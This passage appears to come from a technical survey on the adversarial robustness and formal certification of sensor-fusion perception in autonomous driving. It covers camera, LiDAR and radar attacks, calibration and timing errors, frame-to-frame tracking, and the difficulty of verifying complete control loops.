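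Combining sensors can help a system find objects that one sensor misses, but it does not always protect the system when one sensor is attacked. In simulated scenes, a camera detector missed cars that were far away or similar in colour to the background, while a LiDAR detector missed cars next to benches and grass. Huang and colleagues show examples in which CLOCs, which merges candidate boxes from both kinds of detector, found these cars. Wang and colleagues cite an attack that undermined a camera-LiDAR driving system through the camera alone.

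*Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a similar weakness in five camera-radar models. Moderate changes to the image severely reduced their performance. Changes to the radar data did less harm because the models rely mostly on the camera and filter out doubtful radar readings. For models that label a LiDAR scene, *Perception Beyond the Visible* (2026) finds that adding a corrupted sensor can give worse results than using one reliable sensor alone. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) attributes such failures to fusion making each sensor's features depend on the other's.

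Recent designs therefore estimate how reliable each sensor is. *SARFusion* (2026) describes a detector that chooses between camera, LiDAR and fused data for each object. The design in *Perception Beyond the Visible* gives less weight to unreliable image features. Under sensor failures, it lost 1.2 points of panoptic quality, a score for labelling and separating objects, while a strong earlier model lost about 5. These results are empirical, and an attacker could also target the part that estimates reliability.

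### Calibration and timing

A fusion model depends on accurate values for the relative positions and angles of its sensors. If the LiDAR's mounting turns by 1°, a point 50 metres away appears 0.87 metres to the side of its true position in the image. Timing errors have a similar effect. If a car approaches at 20 metres per second and one sensor's data arrives 50 milliseconds late, the car's positions in the two sensors' data differ by a metre. Each sensor's data may be perfect in both cases, so a small ball around that data does not describe the fault.

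*MSC-Bench* (2025) tests six object detectors and four map-building methods on 16 kinds of corruption, including misalignment and poor synchronisation. These tests provide no guarantees for untested errors. In principle, the grid method from *COMMIT* could certify calibration errors by leaving the image unchanged and rotating the whole point cloud. But rotating 20,000 points at a distance of 20 metres by 0.01° moves them by a total ℓ2 distance of 0.49 metres, or almost two standard deviations at σ = 0.25. The grid would therefore need much finer steps than the 0.1° used for a single car. A full calibration error also has six parameters (three angles and three shifts), so a grid with 100 steps for each would have 10¹² points.

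### From single frames to decisions

A car acts on a sequence of detections, and certifying each frame separately still allows an object's detected position to jump between frames. A detected box 4 metres long can be 1.33 metres too near or too far and still have an IoU of 0.5 with the true box. A detector certified at that threshold could therefore place a stationary car 1.33 metres too near in one frame and 1.33 metres too far in the next. At ten frames per second, the car would seem to move at 27 metres per second. A tracking program can smooth out such jumps, but it can't correct an error that stays the same or grows slowly over many frames. Certifying a track would require an input region that covers whole sequences from both sensors.

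Verifying the decisions a system makes from its sensor data is harder still. According to *From Decoupled to Coupled* (2026), most research on complete control loops covers controllers with a few fully connected layers, which take inputs such as position and speed. Few studies handle camera images directly. For runway landing and lane tracking, researchers have replaced the perception network with a simpler approximation or modelled how the camera forms its image. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes a benchmark in which a small racing car steers by LiDAR. The number of inputs strained the verification tools, and faults in the real sensor limited how far simulation results carried over. For models that combine images with language, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) finds that current certificates apply most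 naturally to individual perception components, and that certifying the whole path from fused inputs to generated answers remains difficult.
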